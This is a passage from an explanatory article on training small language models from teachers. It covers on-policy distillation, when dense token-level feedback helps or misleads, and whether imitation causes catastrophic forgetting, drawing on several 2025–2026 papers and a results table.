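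In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small student learning from a larger teacher reached 38.4% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of its own tokens, compared with 30.2% when trained on all of them. The researchers suggest that the small student may have lacked the capacity to use so much guidance.

Some of the guidance may also be misleading. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) studied a method that rewards a student model for producing a token if reinforcement learning made a teacher model more likely to produce it. The reward depends on the ratio of the teacher's probabilities after and before that training, so a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though the teacher would still almost never produce the token in the first case. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the 10% of positions where the teacher's predictions had changed most,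 accuracy improved in seven of eight settings and stayed the same in the other.

Dense feedback can also fail to show a model how to improve. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a student paired with a teacher that writes very differently. If the student gives a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 0.01%, the usual reward is ln(0.0001/0.5), or −8.5. If the teacher gives it 90% instead, the reward is only +0.6. The student therefore gets heavy penalties that don't show what it should have written, and training became unstable in the paper's tests.

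They instead trained the student toward the teacher's preferred next token at each point in the student's own writing, and also rewarded correct answers. The teacher's feedback now showed which way to change, like a coach saying "too long" instead of "wrong". In the main experiment, average accuracy in mathematics was 45.6%, compared with 41.7% for a method that combined the same kind of rewards with the usual teacher scores.

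### Does imitation make models forget?

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning on a model's own answers with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate fixed answers from elsewhere. They taught a 3-billion-parameter model mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested its other abilities. At similar levels of skill on the new task, the models trained by imitation had forgotten much more.

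Shenfeld and colleagues attribute forgetting to how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. They don't attribute it to dense feedback, although imitation gives feedback on every token and pass-or-fail rewards don't. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. If training only removes the wrong answer, A rises to 75% and B to 25%. If the model learns to imitate examples that all use B, it has to abandon A, its usual answer. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, is 0.22 for the first change and 1.61 for the second.

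Both changes make the model perfectly accurate. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the accurate policy closest to the starting one. With imitation, the final policy depends on the examples.

In a small image-recognition task, one network was trained to imitate the correct labels calculated to require the least change. It forgot even less than a network trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that imitation itself wasn't the problem, at least in that task.

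Hübotter and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion, because their method gives dense feedback on the model's own attempts. One model in the table was trained to imitate successful answers it had written after receiving feedback.

| Training | Programming problems | Average on four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| Imitating answers written after feedback | 42.7% | 41.4% |
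| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Token-by-token self-distillation | 48.8% | 42.4% |

The method with the densest feedback on the model's own attempts caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO. The differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence, but they don't suggest that dense feedback causes extra forgetting.

It is less clear that a model forgets less because it trains on its own answers. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied the source of the training text, how the student matched the teacher, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Forgetting depended on the learning rate, but not necessarily on the source of the text. Their experiments compared forms of distillation, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, so the answer may differ between the two settings.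 Both results would make sense if forgetting depends on how much training changes the model, since large updates and unfamiliar examples can each change it a lot.

### Similar results with different causes

A golfer who relied on a coach may putt worse without the coach, while a model that imitated a teacher still does well on its new task without the teacher but may do worse on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger change to the model disrupts older skills. New learning may interfere with those skills, or the model may have limited capacity, but neither explanation involves relying on feedback.

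The remedies also differ: a coach might comment less often, while a developer worried about forgetting might lower the learning rate or choose examples closer to what the model already writes. Less feedback did help the student in *DIAL-OPD*, but the teacher's scores were never part of its input, so it can't have been relying on them.
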